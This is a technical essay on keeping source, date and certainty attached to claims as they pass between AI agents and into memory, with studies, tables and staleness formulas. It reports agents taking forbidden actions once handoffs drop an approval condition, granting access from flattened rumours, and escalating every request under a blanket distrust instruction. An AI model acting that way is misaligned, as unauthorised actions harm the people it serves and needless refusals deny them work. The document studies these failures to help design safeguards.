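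Prose is the only one of these that works everywhere, including in an email to a person, but each later agent decides again whether to repeat the source and date. Sun and colleagues tested how well handoffs preserve a related kind of information, a missing approval that should stop an action. One agent wrote a handoff, and another acted on it without seeing the underlying policy. After light summarising, 25% of handoffs no longer presented the approval as a condition, but no agent took the forbidden action. With normal handoffs, none presented it as a condition, and agents took the forbidden action in 54.2% of cases.

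Copied fields are easier to check, because software can compare the output with the input. But copying is expensive, because every agent in the chain would have to write out all 24,000 tokens in the earlier example of 120 claim records, and writing tokens usually costs more than reading them. Long strings such as web addresses and hashes are also easy to get slightly wrong, and a hash with one wrong character is useless. If software checks every field and repairs the bad ones from its own copy, the model didn't need to copy them.

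That is the case for letting the software carry the record. Sun and colleagues' control condition did roughly this, passing the original state of the approval straight to the acting agent, and nothing was lost. That result was almost guaranteed because no model had a chance to rewrite the state, but preventing such rewrites is also the purpose of the design. Identifiers for 120 claims would take about 600 tokens, at perhaps five tokens each.

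The model still has to attach each identifier to the right statement. If the summarising agent writes "delivery takes about six weeks [c-0412]", the identifier is valid and its record is intact, but the sentence no longer matches the record. Software can easily catch an invented identifier, and it can catch a missing one if it knows which claims should appear. Catching a mismatch requires comparing the sentence with the stored passage, which belongs with the other checks on claims. When an agent merges two claims into one sentence, it should keep both identifiers.

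A record that sits unread in a store is no help either. An agent that sees only "[c-0412]" has no reason to suspect that the figure is old, and may never look it up. The software can solve this when it builds the next agent's prompt, by adding the most important fields after each identifier:

```
Delivery takes 40 days [c-0412: reported by supplier,
10 Jan 2026; read 3 Mar 2026; standard orders only]
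```

The model reads the date but doesn't have to copy it, because the software adds the line again at the next handoff. This combination seems the best default inside one system. For text that leaves the system, the software can turn the same fields into a sentence or a proper citation. Otherwise the reader gets internal identifiers they can't trace, as in the MS-Agent reports.

Agents don't use all fields equally, so it matters which ones are shown. Sun and colleagues restored the four parts of the original finding to 64 damaged handoffs: the instruction to stop, the missing requirement, the person responsible and the permitted alternative. With all four restored, the rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. Leaving out any one of the last three made no difference to that rate. Without the instruction to stop, agents recognised the obstacle in only 40.6% of runs, against 99.2%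 with the full set, and 7% of runs ended in the forbidden action. By analogy, a source date may work better alongside a plain instruction, such as "check with the supplier before ordering", though nobody has tested this for dates.

### What the Agent2Agent protocol provides

Agents from different organisations can't count on a shared store, so the record has to fit into whatever protocol connects them. The Agent2Agent protocol reached a stable version 1.0 on 12 March 2026, and on 17 August it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. According to the foundation's guide, the protocol standardises the message and three other objects: an Agent Card, which describes an agent and how to reach it; a task, which is a unit of work with a state and a history; and an artifact, which is what the task produces. It has no standard object for a claim, so one message can hold fifty claims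 from fifty sources under a single set of metadata.

The protocol also lets agents work together without revealing their plans or tools to each other, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls opaque execution. This makes sense between companies, but the receiving agent can't inspect the sender's process to find out where a figure came from, so the message has to include any provenance the receiver needs.

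Developers can use A2A extensions to attach a claim's record. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists version numbers for extensions and a way to declare that one is required. The documentation for the project's Go library, pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), describes a parameter that clients use to name the extensions they want. Two companies could therefore agree on a claim-record extension and require it. Until they do, they have only general-purpose metadata, and its labels can mislead. An example in *message format*, a vendor's guide to agent messages, has a timestamp next to a metadata field called "source". The field's value is "gateway", meaning the software that handled the message. An agent that took these fields as the source and date of a claim would repeat the mistake that Google News made with the United Airlines article.

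### What hashes and signatures prove

When a record passes between organisations, the recipient may want to check that nobody has altered it. The sender's software can compute a hash of the record and digitally sign the hash with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record. Both sides have to write the record in the same standard layout before hashing it, because two programs may order the same fields differently and get different hashes.

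Agent2Agent uses this method for Agent Cards, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes the steps. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that signing a card is optional and that clients should check a signature if there is one. Clients also have to decide which signers to trust and what to do when someone withdraws a key. A signed card helps establish who published an agent's description. It doesn't cover the claims the agent later sends, which need their own signatures.

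Suppose the search agent signs its record of the 40-day delivery time. On 20 March the planning agent can use the signature to confirm that the record came from the search agent and that the passage, source date and retrieval date haven't changed since 3 March. The signature doesn't show whether the 40-day figure was correct when the search agent recorded it, or whether the supplier has since changed its terms. It also doesn't prove that the supplier wrote the notice, which would require the supplier's own signature.

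If the Chicago Tribune had signed the United Airlines article in 2002, the signature would still have been valid in September 2008. It would have prevented the confusion only if the signed text had included the date and somebody had checked it.

Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, makes a similar distinction. The paper is an individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, not an agreed standard. It describes a signed record of what an agent did. To stay short, the record uses addresses or hashes to refer to the permission the agent had and the state of its memory when it acted. Rampalli warns that a reference only shows that the sender claims to have a permission or a source, so the recipient has to open it and check. As one heading puts it, "Tamper-evidence is not honesty",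 because a system can sign a false record as easily as a true one.

A signature on "40 calendar days" doesn't cover a rewording such as "about six weeks". The summarising agent can sign its own sentence together with the hash of the record it started from. If the planning agent later finds that the figure has changed, the two signed versions show which agent changed it. For cooperating agents, being able to trace changes this way is probably the most useful thing about signatures, more useful than protection against forgery.

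### Recovering authorship from the text alone

Sometimes the record is lost, as when someone pastes an agent's report into an email. Researchers have tried to hide information about authorship in a text's wording, where it can survive copying.

Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent a secret key. Before the agent's model chooses each token, the key slightly raises the chances of some tokens and lowers those of others. Readers don't notice, but an auditor who has all the keys can check which agent's pattern best fits each 64-token window of the text. A lasting change in the best fit marks the point where one agent's text ends and another's begins.

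With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Ordinary language models guessing from the text alone got less than a third right. Nian and colleagues also tried the method on logs of failed tasks. When the log included the agents' names, a model identified the agent at fault in 54% of cases. This fell to 4% without the names and was 24% with names recovered from the hidden pattern. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by about five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the segments with text that had no pattern.

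A pattern of this kind identifies whoever wrote the final wording, so if the summarising agent rewrites everything, the search agent's pattern is lost. Chang and Echizen (2025), in *The Chronicles of Foundation AI for Forensics of Multi-Agent Provenance*, deal with this by hiding the whole sequence of contributors in the text. At each step, the system reads the sequence from the incoming text, adds the current agent, and hides the longer sequence in the new text. Each possible sequence favours its own half of the vocabulary, so the decoder identifies the sequence by finding which half the text uses most.

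The decoder has to try every possible sequence. With n agents and T steps, there are (n + 1)^T of them, counting steps not yet taken. Four agents and six steps give 15,625, while ten agents and ten steps give about 26 billion. In Chang and Echizen's tests, a stronger preference for the favoured words made recovery nearly perfect but made the text less natural. They tested at most four agents and six steps, with a very small model.

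Both methods need the agents to cooperate and the developer to control how the model picks each token, which developers who rent a model over the internet often can't do. An auditor might learn from them that the summarising agent wrote a paragraph and the search agent contributed before it, but not that a claim came from the supplier's notice or when the notice was dated, which a claim record would show. "Delivery takes 40 days" is also far shorter than a 64-token window, so an auditor can attribute it only along with the sentences around it. The methods are useful for investigating a text that has lost its record, but they don't replace keeping one.

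### The privacy cost of long histories

The more complete a record is, the more it reveals. If the company gives a customer the full history of the 40-day figure, the customer learns which supplier the company uses, when it was planning its order, and which agents and tools it runs. Rampalli points out that a memory's provenance can show which sources an agent has read. For a law firm or a hospital, that list alone may be confidential.

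Replacing the sensitive fields with hashes gives limited protection. A hash can't be reversed, but anyone can hash a list of likely values and look for a match. A date within a known year has at most 366 possible values, and a supplier's name may come from a trade directory of a few thousand. Adding a long random string to the value before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays secret.

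Sending less is safer. The recipient of a delivery time needs the source, the source date, the retrieval date, the status and any conditions, but can usually do without the prompts, tool calls and intermediate drafts. If even the supplier's name is confidential, the message can give the kind of source and its date, but the recipient has to accept that it can't check the claim on its own. Rampalli also advises recipients to delete any provenance they look up after making their decision. That protects the sources but makes it harder to find out later who relied on a claim that turned out to be wrong. The organisation that created the record should therefore keep the full history and a list of the recipients.

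## Summarising and storing claims without making them sound more certain

An agent can receive a claim with its record intact and then drop the record when it writes the claim to memory. Condensing claims into short memories causes some of the same changes as passing them along a chain of agents, but the changes last longer because agents that read the memory weeks later usually can't see the original conversation.

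### How "a user mentioned" disappears

Suppose a buyer at the company types into a chat, "Someone at the supplier mentioned delivery is running at about 40 days at the moment." A model then condenses the chat into memories in one pass, but the changes it makes to the claim are easier to see one at a time.

| Change | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | Someone at the supplier mentioned delivery is running at about 40 days at the moment |
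| The model drops the speaker | The supplier's delivery is running at about 40 days at the moment |
| It drops the words that limit the claim | The supplier's delivery is running at 40 days |
| It rewrites the verb as a general present | The supplier delivers in 40 days |

Ordinary instructions lead to these changes. The default prompt in Kwon's experiments asked for "durable facts" in the form of "short standalone statements". In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested seven sets of writing instructions, most adapted from memory products. One set tells the model not to add provenance metadata, and another rules out "confidence commentary". A model that follows such instructions well will delete phrases like "someone mentioned".

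A summary can make a possibly temporary fact sound permanent through a change of verb form that is easy to overlook. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) had models write notes from pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida", which suggests that the job may be temporary, and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, three models put both statements in the simple present, turning "am working" into "works". They never made the opposite change.

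Three memory products, mem0, Graphiti and Letta, made the same change. Graphiti made it to 47 statements in one run. Of the resulting facts, 40 were identical to those it wrote from the "I work" versions, so no reader could tell from the text which version they came from.

Consolidation can also add details that make a claim look better supported. Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gave mem0 the sentence "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." mem0 stored that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026", which omits that this was a rumour and adds a date that was not in the sentence.

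How much this matters depends on the material. Kwon examined 20 bad memories from conversations written to contain hearsay, and 11 of them had lost a hedge, an attribution or a similar qualifier. Only 2 of 29 bad memories from business emails had lost one, and the other 27 were wrong, invented or inferred. The samples are small, but they suggest a team should look at its own bad memories before deciding what to fix.

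### What agents do with the flat version

Kwon's conversations about Alice, who had lost her administrator role, show how an honest remark can cause harm. Mem0 stored that she "was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored that the promotion happened "last week". Both statements were true of the past, but the news that she had lost the role came in a different session, so neither product had the information to correct them.

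According to Kwon, the access-control agent that used these memories granted every request above Alice's real level, so its rates of 69% and 75% mostly reflect which requests the test contained.

To find out what the agent was responding to, Kwon left out the memory products and put the false claim directly into the prompt, in several wordings. Five models each decided on 72 requests per wording.

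| Wording of the false claim | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% with all five models |
| The same, with a user as the source | 81% with three models, 79% and 47% with the others |
| The same, with the "system of record" as the source | 81% with all five |
| "Alice is probably an admin" | 0% to 40% |
| "Rumor has it Alice is an admin" | 0% with four models, 40% with one |
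| Recorded but never verified | 0% or 1% |

The phrasing mattered much more than the named source. In a second task, approving expenses against a budget, naming a source made no difference, although some models also ignored "probably" there. An agent that reads "a user says delivery takes 40 days" may well treat it like "delivery takes 40 days".

The word "reportedly" was especially ineffective. With four of the five models, "Alice is reportedly an admin" led to as many wrong grants as the flat statement. The doubt usually appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, but the model granted the request anyway. The doubt never appeared with GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B. A note such as "reported by supplier" may therefore do little by itself. Newer models may handle such cues better. GPT-5.4 wrongly granted only 5% of requests across the hearsay wordings, but the smaller GPT-5.4 mini wrongly granted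 41%.

Kwon also tested labelling the record as unverified. Without the label, all five models wrongly granted 77% of requests. With it, the rate fell to 18% for Claude Sonnet and 33% for Claude Haiku, but only to 71% for Llama, and it did not change for GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. Kwon recommends rewording the claim itself because similar words had worked much better inside the claim's own sentence, although the exact wording also differed between the two tests.

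Kwon also tried a stronger version, telling the agent that the record was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on it. Wrong grants fell to zero with every model. But when Kwon gave the same instruction with a correct record, the agents still escalated every request.

Letting three of the models check the memory against an official directory, which listed Alice as a viewer, restored correct decisions. They decided every request correctly and escalated none. The directory was correct by design, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it were also out of date. The tests also used constructed scenarios.

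### The same claim from two speakers

Zhan and colleagues studied the problem in terms of authority, meaning what an agent may do with a claim given its source. Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, has 350 pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair contain the same claim and differ only in who makes it.

In one pair of cases, a user asks about a cancellation policy. In the first case, the user adds that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, the user doesn't mention a city, but the policy lookup returns a third-party report that they live there. If a later task needs the city, the agent may use the stored city in the first case but should ask the user in the second.

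Seven models wrote memories under each of the seven sets of instructions. Zhan and colleagues counted an upgrade when a memory presented an unconfirmed claim as established, for example "The user's home city is Asterhaven." On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the unconfirmed claims, and at least one upgrade occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations of model and instructions. The exception was GPT-5.5 with instructions adapted from Mem0, which made no upgrades because it stored none of the 350 unconfirmed claims.

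The average is low mainly because the models left out 74% of the unconfirmed claims. They upgraded more than two-thirds of those they stored. Two sets of instructions show how misleading the overall rate can be:

| Instruction about sources | Unconfirmed claims stored, of 2,450 | Stored claims upgraded | Overall upgrade rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not add provenance metadata | 419 | 96% | 16.4% |
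| Add a caveat to uncertain or reported information (adapted from LangMem) | 831 | 47% | 16.0% |

To reduce the effect of omissions, Zhan and colleagues marked the sentence containing the claim and told the models to store it. The upgrade rate rose to 55.8%. When they also told the models to distinguish what the user had said from what an assistant had suggested or a third party had reported, the rate fell to 9.9%, and the models stored almost as many claims as before.

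This instruction is easy to add, but its effect varies by model. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 0.6% of claims and GPT-5.4 mini upgraded 29.7%. Panthi and colleagues found larger differences when they told models to preserve tense. Two models stopped changing the verb, while two others changed it more often.

A final test followed claims from the conversation to an action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, and Qwen3.7-Max identified the message each memory came from. Ordinary code then labelled the memory "Authorized" if the message's sender was a user, "Attested" if it was an assistant and "Unendorsed" if it was a tool. These labels matched the reference labels for 98.7% of 4,453 memories.

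Without labels, the acting agent took the unauthorised action in 59 of 350 cases (16.9%). With labels, it never did, and it completed 140 authorised tasks instead of 139. The 350 cases came from only 50 original conversations, so the true rate with labels could still be a few percent. Labels also couldn't restore claims the writer had left out. Gemini had stored only 256 of the 350 authorised claims.

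### Why labels failed in one study and worked in the other

Kwon's "unverified" label often had no effect, while the labels in AuthMem-Bench stopped every unauthorised action in the final test. The labels differed in content, and so did the agents' instructions for using them.

| | Kwon's "unverified" label | Kwon's distrust instruction | Zhan and colleagues' labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Recorded earlier and never reconciled | Known to be unreliable | Authorized, Attested or Unendorsed |
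| Rule for the agent | None | Escalate if the decision depends on this record | Use an unendorsed claim in a protected action only after confirmation |
| Different labels for usable and unusable claims | No | No | Yes |
| Result | Varied by model | The agent stopped deciding | The agent blocked unauthorised actions and still completed authorised tasks |

Zhan and colleagues also ran a test that nearly reproduces Kwon's results. They gave the memory directly to seven acting models and varied only its wording and label.

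| What the agent saw | Unauthorised actions | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| The plain claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The plain claim and a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The plain claim, always labelled "Unendorsed" | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The plain claim with the correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and the correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

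The general warning made agents act less often, whether or not they should have acted. When everything was labelled "Unendorsed", agents stopped doing almost anything, much as they did under Kwon's distrust instruction. Correct labels prevented most of the unauthorised actions without discouraging agents from acting when they should.

The two studies are fairly consistent. A label seems to help when it separates claims an agent may act on from claims it may not, and when the agent has a rule for each label. Neither study tested the three labels without the rule, so the importance of the rule is an inference. Model choice also matters, since GPT-5.4 mini still took the unauthorised action in 33.1% of cases when it saw a plain claim with the correct label.

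AuthMem-Bench's labels describe permission, not truth, and its rules would need some adjustment for the supplier example. The search agent reads the supplier's notice through a tool, so the 40-day figure would count as "Unendorsed", even though the supplier is the best authority on its own delivery times. Zhan and colleagues note that a system can have a separate label for trusted tools.

### Keeping the qualification through the next summary

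A label also has to remain when the claim is summarised again. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) compared putting a qualification in brackets after the claim with putting the same qualification in labelled fields for source and certainty. A model condensed eight notes, one containing the claim, to 25 or 12 words in total. A reader that saw only this summary then judged whether the claim still came across as qualified.

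| Form | Qualification survived, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qualification survived, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In brackets | 14.4% | 40.8% |
| Labelled fields | 30.3% | 56.1% |

Kwon published a prediction, then repeated the test on Haiku with 60 new claims and found almost the same difference. Even with fields, Haiku lost the qualification about 70% of the time. Such tight limits are unusual, and with more room the fields made little difference.

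Full sentences, such as "This came from the supplier. It is unconfirmed," did about as well as fields. Adding irrelevant text to make the note longer did not help. The main advantage of fields is that a program can check whether they are there. Hedges in free text are much harder to detect. In the *FACTWASH* tests, Kwon's word lists found 66% of the hedges and 49% of the attributions that experts had marked.

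Fields worked poorly when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team named Helsinki as the responsible office and the account plan listed Berlin, and a single source field had to hold both. A record should have a separate entry for each source.

A qualification that is kept may still have no effect on the agent that reads it, as happened with the "unverified" label, so the sentence stating the claim should be tentative too. In the June study, Kwon told the memory writer to keep hedges and attributions. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 45% to 10%, and the agent still acted on statements that were originally confident.

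Writing each new summary from the original text also helps, for the same reason as in Liu's games. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly condensed their experience of tasks into memory. Their performance sometimes rose and then fell, in some cases below that of the same agents without memory.

### What each option costs

Verbatim storage keeps the hedges, dates and verb forms, but agents have to read more text. An also compared verbatim passages with extracted facts in an otherwise identical system. Answers based on the passages were 15.9 percentage points more accurate on one test and 22.0 points more accurate on another. Using passages cost 65% more per question, but the cost per thousand correct answers was about the same, at $12.50 against $11.90. Storing both had no detectable effect on accuracy compared with storing passages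 alone. However, agents with verbatim passages were worse at declining questions that the conversation didn't answer.

Sending the whole history each time avoids the risk that a search misses the right passage, but it is expensive over a long conversation. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared this with using facts extracted by a system built on Mem0. GPT-5-mini was 33 to 35 percentage points more accurate with the full history on two tests and 7 points more accurate on a third. For a history of 100,000 tokens, using the extracted facts became cheaper after about ten turns, even with the discount providers give for repeated text.

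| Option | Main cost | What it keeps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim passage | More text to read for each question | The original wording | The reader may ignore a hedge |
| Summary that keeps hedges | A few words per claim | A tentative claim that is quick to read | Some models don't follow the instruction |
| Structured status | A few fields, and perhaps another model call | The source and the permitted use | Depends on a correct label and a clear rule |

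The options work best together. Panthi and colleagues tested a record that combined the user's exact words, a short version of the fact, its grammatical form and the date. The main model in that test, GLM-5.2, had to decide whether to act on a remembered fact or ask the user first. It treated facts that users had presented as ongoing much like settled ones when it read free-text notes, but asked about the ongoing ones more often when it read the records. In a related test, Kimi K2.6 did the opposite and acted more readily on "is working" than on "works", so a designer should test the format on the model that will read it.

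In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also stored raw evidence separately from claims and treated only supported claims as facts. Their system outperformed existing memory systems on two tests, especially on questions about sources and times.

Checking memories as an agent writes them is not yet a good substitute for storing the evidence. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), checks with a Qwen model kept about 90% of valid memories but also accepted 77% to 85% of memories the conversation didn't support.

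### The supplier summary, rewritten

The summarising agent's message of 5 March, "Delivery takes 40 days," should not go into memory in that form. A better entry would be:

```
Claim: In a notice dated 10 January 2026, the supplier gave
  a delivery time of 40 calendar days for standard orders.
  Nobody has confirmed it since.
Exact words: "Delivery time is 40 calendar days from receipt
  of order."
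Read: 3 March 2026
Status: reported by the supplier, not verified
Use: rough planning; ask the supplier before ordering
Full record: c-0412
```

The claim is in the past tense and includes the date and the doubt, so a later agent that copies only the claim will still pass on both. The "Use" line gives the agent a rule to follow, which Kwon's "unverified" label did not. The rule is specific to this claim because if every entry told agents to ask first, they would go back to escalating everything.

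The entry has no field for an end date, although the full record shows that the search agent did not find one. Panthi and colleagues found that when Graphiti's empty field appeared as "valid until: not set", models became more confident that a temporary fact was still true.

The planning agent may also store its own conclusion, "Parts arrive on 29 April." If it has room for only one entry, it should keep the delivery time and its source instead. Any agent can recalculate the arrival date from the order date and the delivery time, but an agent that has only "29 April" can't tell which figure to check with the supplier. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), models whose memory held a wrong conclusion without its basis repeated it confidently, while models with an empty memory declined to answer.

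## Deciding whether a relayed fact is still fresh enough to use

Under the rewritten memory entry, agents should ask the supplier before ordering. Whether this check is worthwhile depends on how often the fact changes, how old the claim is, and how serious a mistake would be.

### The chance that a claim still holds

Suppose the supplier changes its delivery time once every 90 days on average. The change rate, r, is then 1/90 per day. If a change is equally likely on any day, the chance of getting through 69 days without one is 89/90 multiplied by itself 69 times, or about 46%. Dividing the time into ever shorter steps turns this product into a formula for a claim of age t:

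chance that the claim still holds = exp(−rt)

exp(−rt) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −rt. On 20 March, the answer depends heavily on which date the planning agent counts from.

| Date the agent counts from | Age on 20 March | Chance that 40 days still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Source date, 10 January | 69 days | 46% |
| Retrieval date, 3 March | 17 days | 83% |
| Relay date, 5 March | 15 days | 85% |

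For a dated notice, only the first row is right. The relay date makes the figure look almost twice as reliable as it is.

A derived claim can't be fresher than the claims behind it. The arrival date of 29 April depends on the 40-day figure, so it also has a 46% chance of being right. When a conclusion depends on several claims that change independently, its chance of being right is the product of theirs. If the arrival date also relied on a 30-day-old shipping schedule that changes about once a year, the chance would fall to 43%.

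### When rereading a page restarts the clock

A claim's age should be measured from the last date the source affirmed it. If the supplier maintains a page headed "Current delivery times", each reading of the page counts as a new statement by the supplier. An agent that read the page on 3 March has a 17-day-old claim on 20 March. If it rereads the page that day, the claim's age resets to zero, even if the text hasn't changed.

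Looking for a later notice is more useful than rereading the one of 10 January. Rereading doesn't show that the claim is still current, because the supplier would probably leave the old notice online after issuing a new one. If the supplier posts every change in one list and the January notice is still the latest, checking the list is as good as reading a maintained page.

Even a maintained page can be out of date. If the supplier usually takes five days to update it, the agent can add five days to the information's age. An agent that can't tell whether a page is maintained should treat it as a dated notice, which at worst leads to an unnecessary lookup.

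### When a new lookup pays

Let c be the cost of a lookup and L the cost of acting on a wrong claim, in the same units. Without a lookup, the expected loss is L multiplied by the chance that the fact has changed. A lookup pays when

L × (1 − exp(−rt)) > c

Solving for t gives the age beyond which the agent should look again:

t > −ln(1 − c/L) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm. With c = 2, L = 100 and one change per 90 days, the threshold is about 1.8 days. If a lookup costs as much as the mistake or more, it never pays. A time-to-live is such a threshold written down in advance as a fixed period, and the right period varies enormously between facts. These are the thresholds for a lookup cost of 2:

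| Average time between changes | A mistake costs 100 | A mistake costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 73 seconds | 13 minutes |
| 1 day | 29 minutes | 5.4 hours |
| 90 days | 1.8 days | 20 days |
| 10 years | 74 days | 2.2 years |

The relay date doesn't always change the decision. If the threshold is 1.8 days, the planning agent should ask the supplier in either case, since both 69 days and 15 days exceed it. But if asking holds up the order at a cost of 30, the threshold rises to 32 days. An agent that counts from 10 January still asks, but one that counts from 5 March doesn't, and it saves 30 while exposing itself to an expected loss of 54.

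Easy lookups don't remove the danger either. If the summarising agent had sent its message on 19 March, the claim would have looked one day old, which is under even the 1.8-day threshold.

The formula assumes that a lookup always reveals the current value. If it catches only half of all changes, perhaps because the supplier's website lags behind its sales office, the agent should double c, which raises the threshold to 3.7 days. The formula also treats every error as equally serious, although a change from 40 days to 41 hardly matters. It counts only the present decision too, but when other agents will reuse the result, one lookup serves several decisions and it makes sense to check earlier.

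An estimate that treats any change as making the claim false is too pessimistic for facts that can change back. A part that switches between "in stock" and "out of stock" once every 90 days on average has a 46% chance of not switching at all in 69 days, but a 61% chance of being in the same state after 69 days.

### Estimating the change rate

The simplest estimate of the change rate is the number of changes divided by the length of the observation period. Four changes in 360 days gives one per 90 days, but with so few changes the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from one change every 35 days to one every 330, so the chance that a 69-day-old figure still holds could be anywhere from 14% to 81%. Pooling the histories of similar suppliers narrows the range. A supplier with no recorded changes in 360 days could still plausibly change once every 120 days, so an agent shouldn't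 treat its change rate as zero.

Periodic checks also miss changes, because two changes between visits look like one. Junghoo Cho and Hector Garcia-Molina worked out a correction for web crawlers in 2003. If an agent makes n visits at a regular interval and finds a change on X of them, then

r = −ln((n − X)/n) / interval

If 4 of 12 monthly visits found a change, the plain count gives one change every 90 days, and the corrected estimate is one every 74 days. If every visit finds a change, the visits are too far apart for the formula to work.

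The assumption of a constant rate is harder to fix. Suppose the supplier spends nine-tenths of its time in calm periods, with one change every 810 days, and the rest in shortages, with one change every 10 days. The average is still one change every 90 days, but neither period has that rate. The old figure has a 92% chance of still holding if the whole 69 days fall in a calm period, and about a 0.1% chance if they fall in a shortage. With the original costs, the lookup threshold is 16 days in a calm period and 5 hours in a shortage. A recent change is therefore a reason to check more often for a while.

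Some facts change on a schedule. If a supplier revises its price list every 1 January, a price that is nearly a year old is safe on 31 December, but one that is two days old may be wrong on 1 January. For such facts, the period recorded with the claim is a better guide than any rate of change. A single event can also make many facts out of date at once. An agent with 100 claims that each have an 85% chance of holding might expect about 15 errors, but if one port closure affects all the suppliers, the errors will occur together.

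### How web caches add up age

Web caches have long had to deal with copies of copies. Under the HTTP caching standard, RFC 9111 of 2022, a server can give a page a lifetime, such as 60 minutes, and a cache can normally reuse its copy until the copy's age reaches that lifetime. A cache that passes the page on includes its age in a field called Age. The next cache calculates as follows:

```
age on arrival = the larger of
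    Age field + duration of the request
    time of arrival - Date field
current age = age on arrival + time in this cache
```

Suppose a server sends a page at 12:00 with a lifetime of 60 minutes. Cache A passes it to cache B after 40 minutes, and B passes it to cache C after another 15. Ignoring transmission times, they can use it until:

| Cache | Receives the page | Age on arrival | Usable until | Usable until, if each cache restarts the age |
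|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12:00 | 0 minutes | 13:00 | 13:00 |
| B | 12:40 | 40 minutes | 13:00 | 13:40 |
| C | 12:55 | 55 minutes | 13:00 | 13:55 |

If every cache reset a page's age to zero and passed it on just before it expired, three caches could keep a page with a one-hour lifetime in use for three hours. The Date field guards against this because it records when the server produced the response. Even if one cache omits the Age field, the next can calculate the age from that date, provided that its clock agrees with the server's and nobody has altered the date.

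A chain of agents can easily lose track of a fact's age when a summarising agent drops the original dates and the message software adds a new one. If three agents in a row each treat a delivery time as fresh for a week after receiving it, the last may use it when it is three weeks old. The chance that it is still correct is then 79%, compared with 93% after one week.

A cache can send the server the version label of its copy, and if the server replies that the page hasn't changed, the cache can legitimately restart the copy's age. That is enough for a cache, whose copy only has to match the page, but an agent needs the claim on the page to still be true. On 3 March, the supplier's server would have sent the January notice with an age of zero because it had just produced the response, although the notice was 52 days old.

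When a server gives no lifetime, a cache may estimate one. The standard mentions 10% of the time since the last modification as a typical choice. On 3 March, this gives the supplier's notice a lifetime of about 17 hours when counted from its misleading modification date of 24 February, or about five days when counted from 10 January. The rule is a crude estimate of the change rate from a single observation, so one wrong date distorts the result.

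Passing on a date is simpler than passing on a running age. Each claim record holds the date from which the claim's age should be counted, and every agent passes that date on unchanged. When someone wants to use the claim, software subtracts that date from the current date to get the claim's age.

### A newer date on an older fact

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested what happens when an outdated claim has a misleading date. In one scenario, an authoritative calendar entry in the prompt puts a meeting in Room B, while a stored note puts it in Room A. They ran 150 such scenarios on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. With a plain stale note, the three larger models never chose the old value, and the smallest chose it 19% of the time.

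Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the note in all 16 combinations. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the rate at which models followed the note.

| Change to the stale note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated newer than the correct entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Label identifying it as a note removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
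| Placed first | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

The date had an effect as soon as the stale note was one day newer, and the effect hardly grew after that. The larger models could read the dates correctly, as a separate test confirmed. Their mistake was arguably reasonable, since a newer entry should usually replace an older one. Restoring the note's label removed the effect.

In the supplier example, a relay date could cause this error. Suppose the planning agent also finds a notice of 15 February that gives a delivery time of 60 days. By true source dates, the February notice is the newer entry. But if the 40-day claim is dated 5 March, when it was relayed, an agent that correctly prefers the newer entry will choose the outdated 40-day figure.

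In a further test, accurate dates and sources helped models choose the current entry over an old one. When neither entry was marked, the 8B model chose correctly 41% of the time. Adding each entry's source and timestamp raised this to 95%. The smallest model improved from 49% to 79%, and reached 95% only when the stale entry was removed beforehand. Telling models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse. These were small models, so the percentages don't predict how a frontier model would perform.

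A false date can also mislead a model earlier, when it ranks search results. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) added artificial publication dates to passages without changing their content. All seven models tested ranked passages higher when they had newer dates. The dates reversed more than a quarter of Llama 3 8B's preferences between pairs of passages.

### Old and new versions side by side

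An agent may have the current fact in its prompt and still use the old one. *StaleBench* tested this with facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete plays for. In one comparison, two memory systems were asked 468 questions. For each question, both returned the same statement first, and that statement was current 98.9% of the time. One system also returned outdated versions, while the other had overwritten them.

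| What the model saw | Qwen2.5 14B | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new versions, no dates | 32.7% correct | 68.4% correct |
| Old and new versions, with years | 98.3% | 95.7% |
| New version only, no dates | 98.3% | 97.9% |

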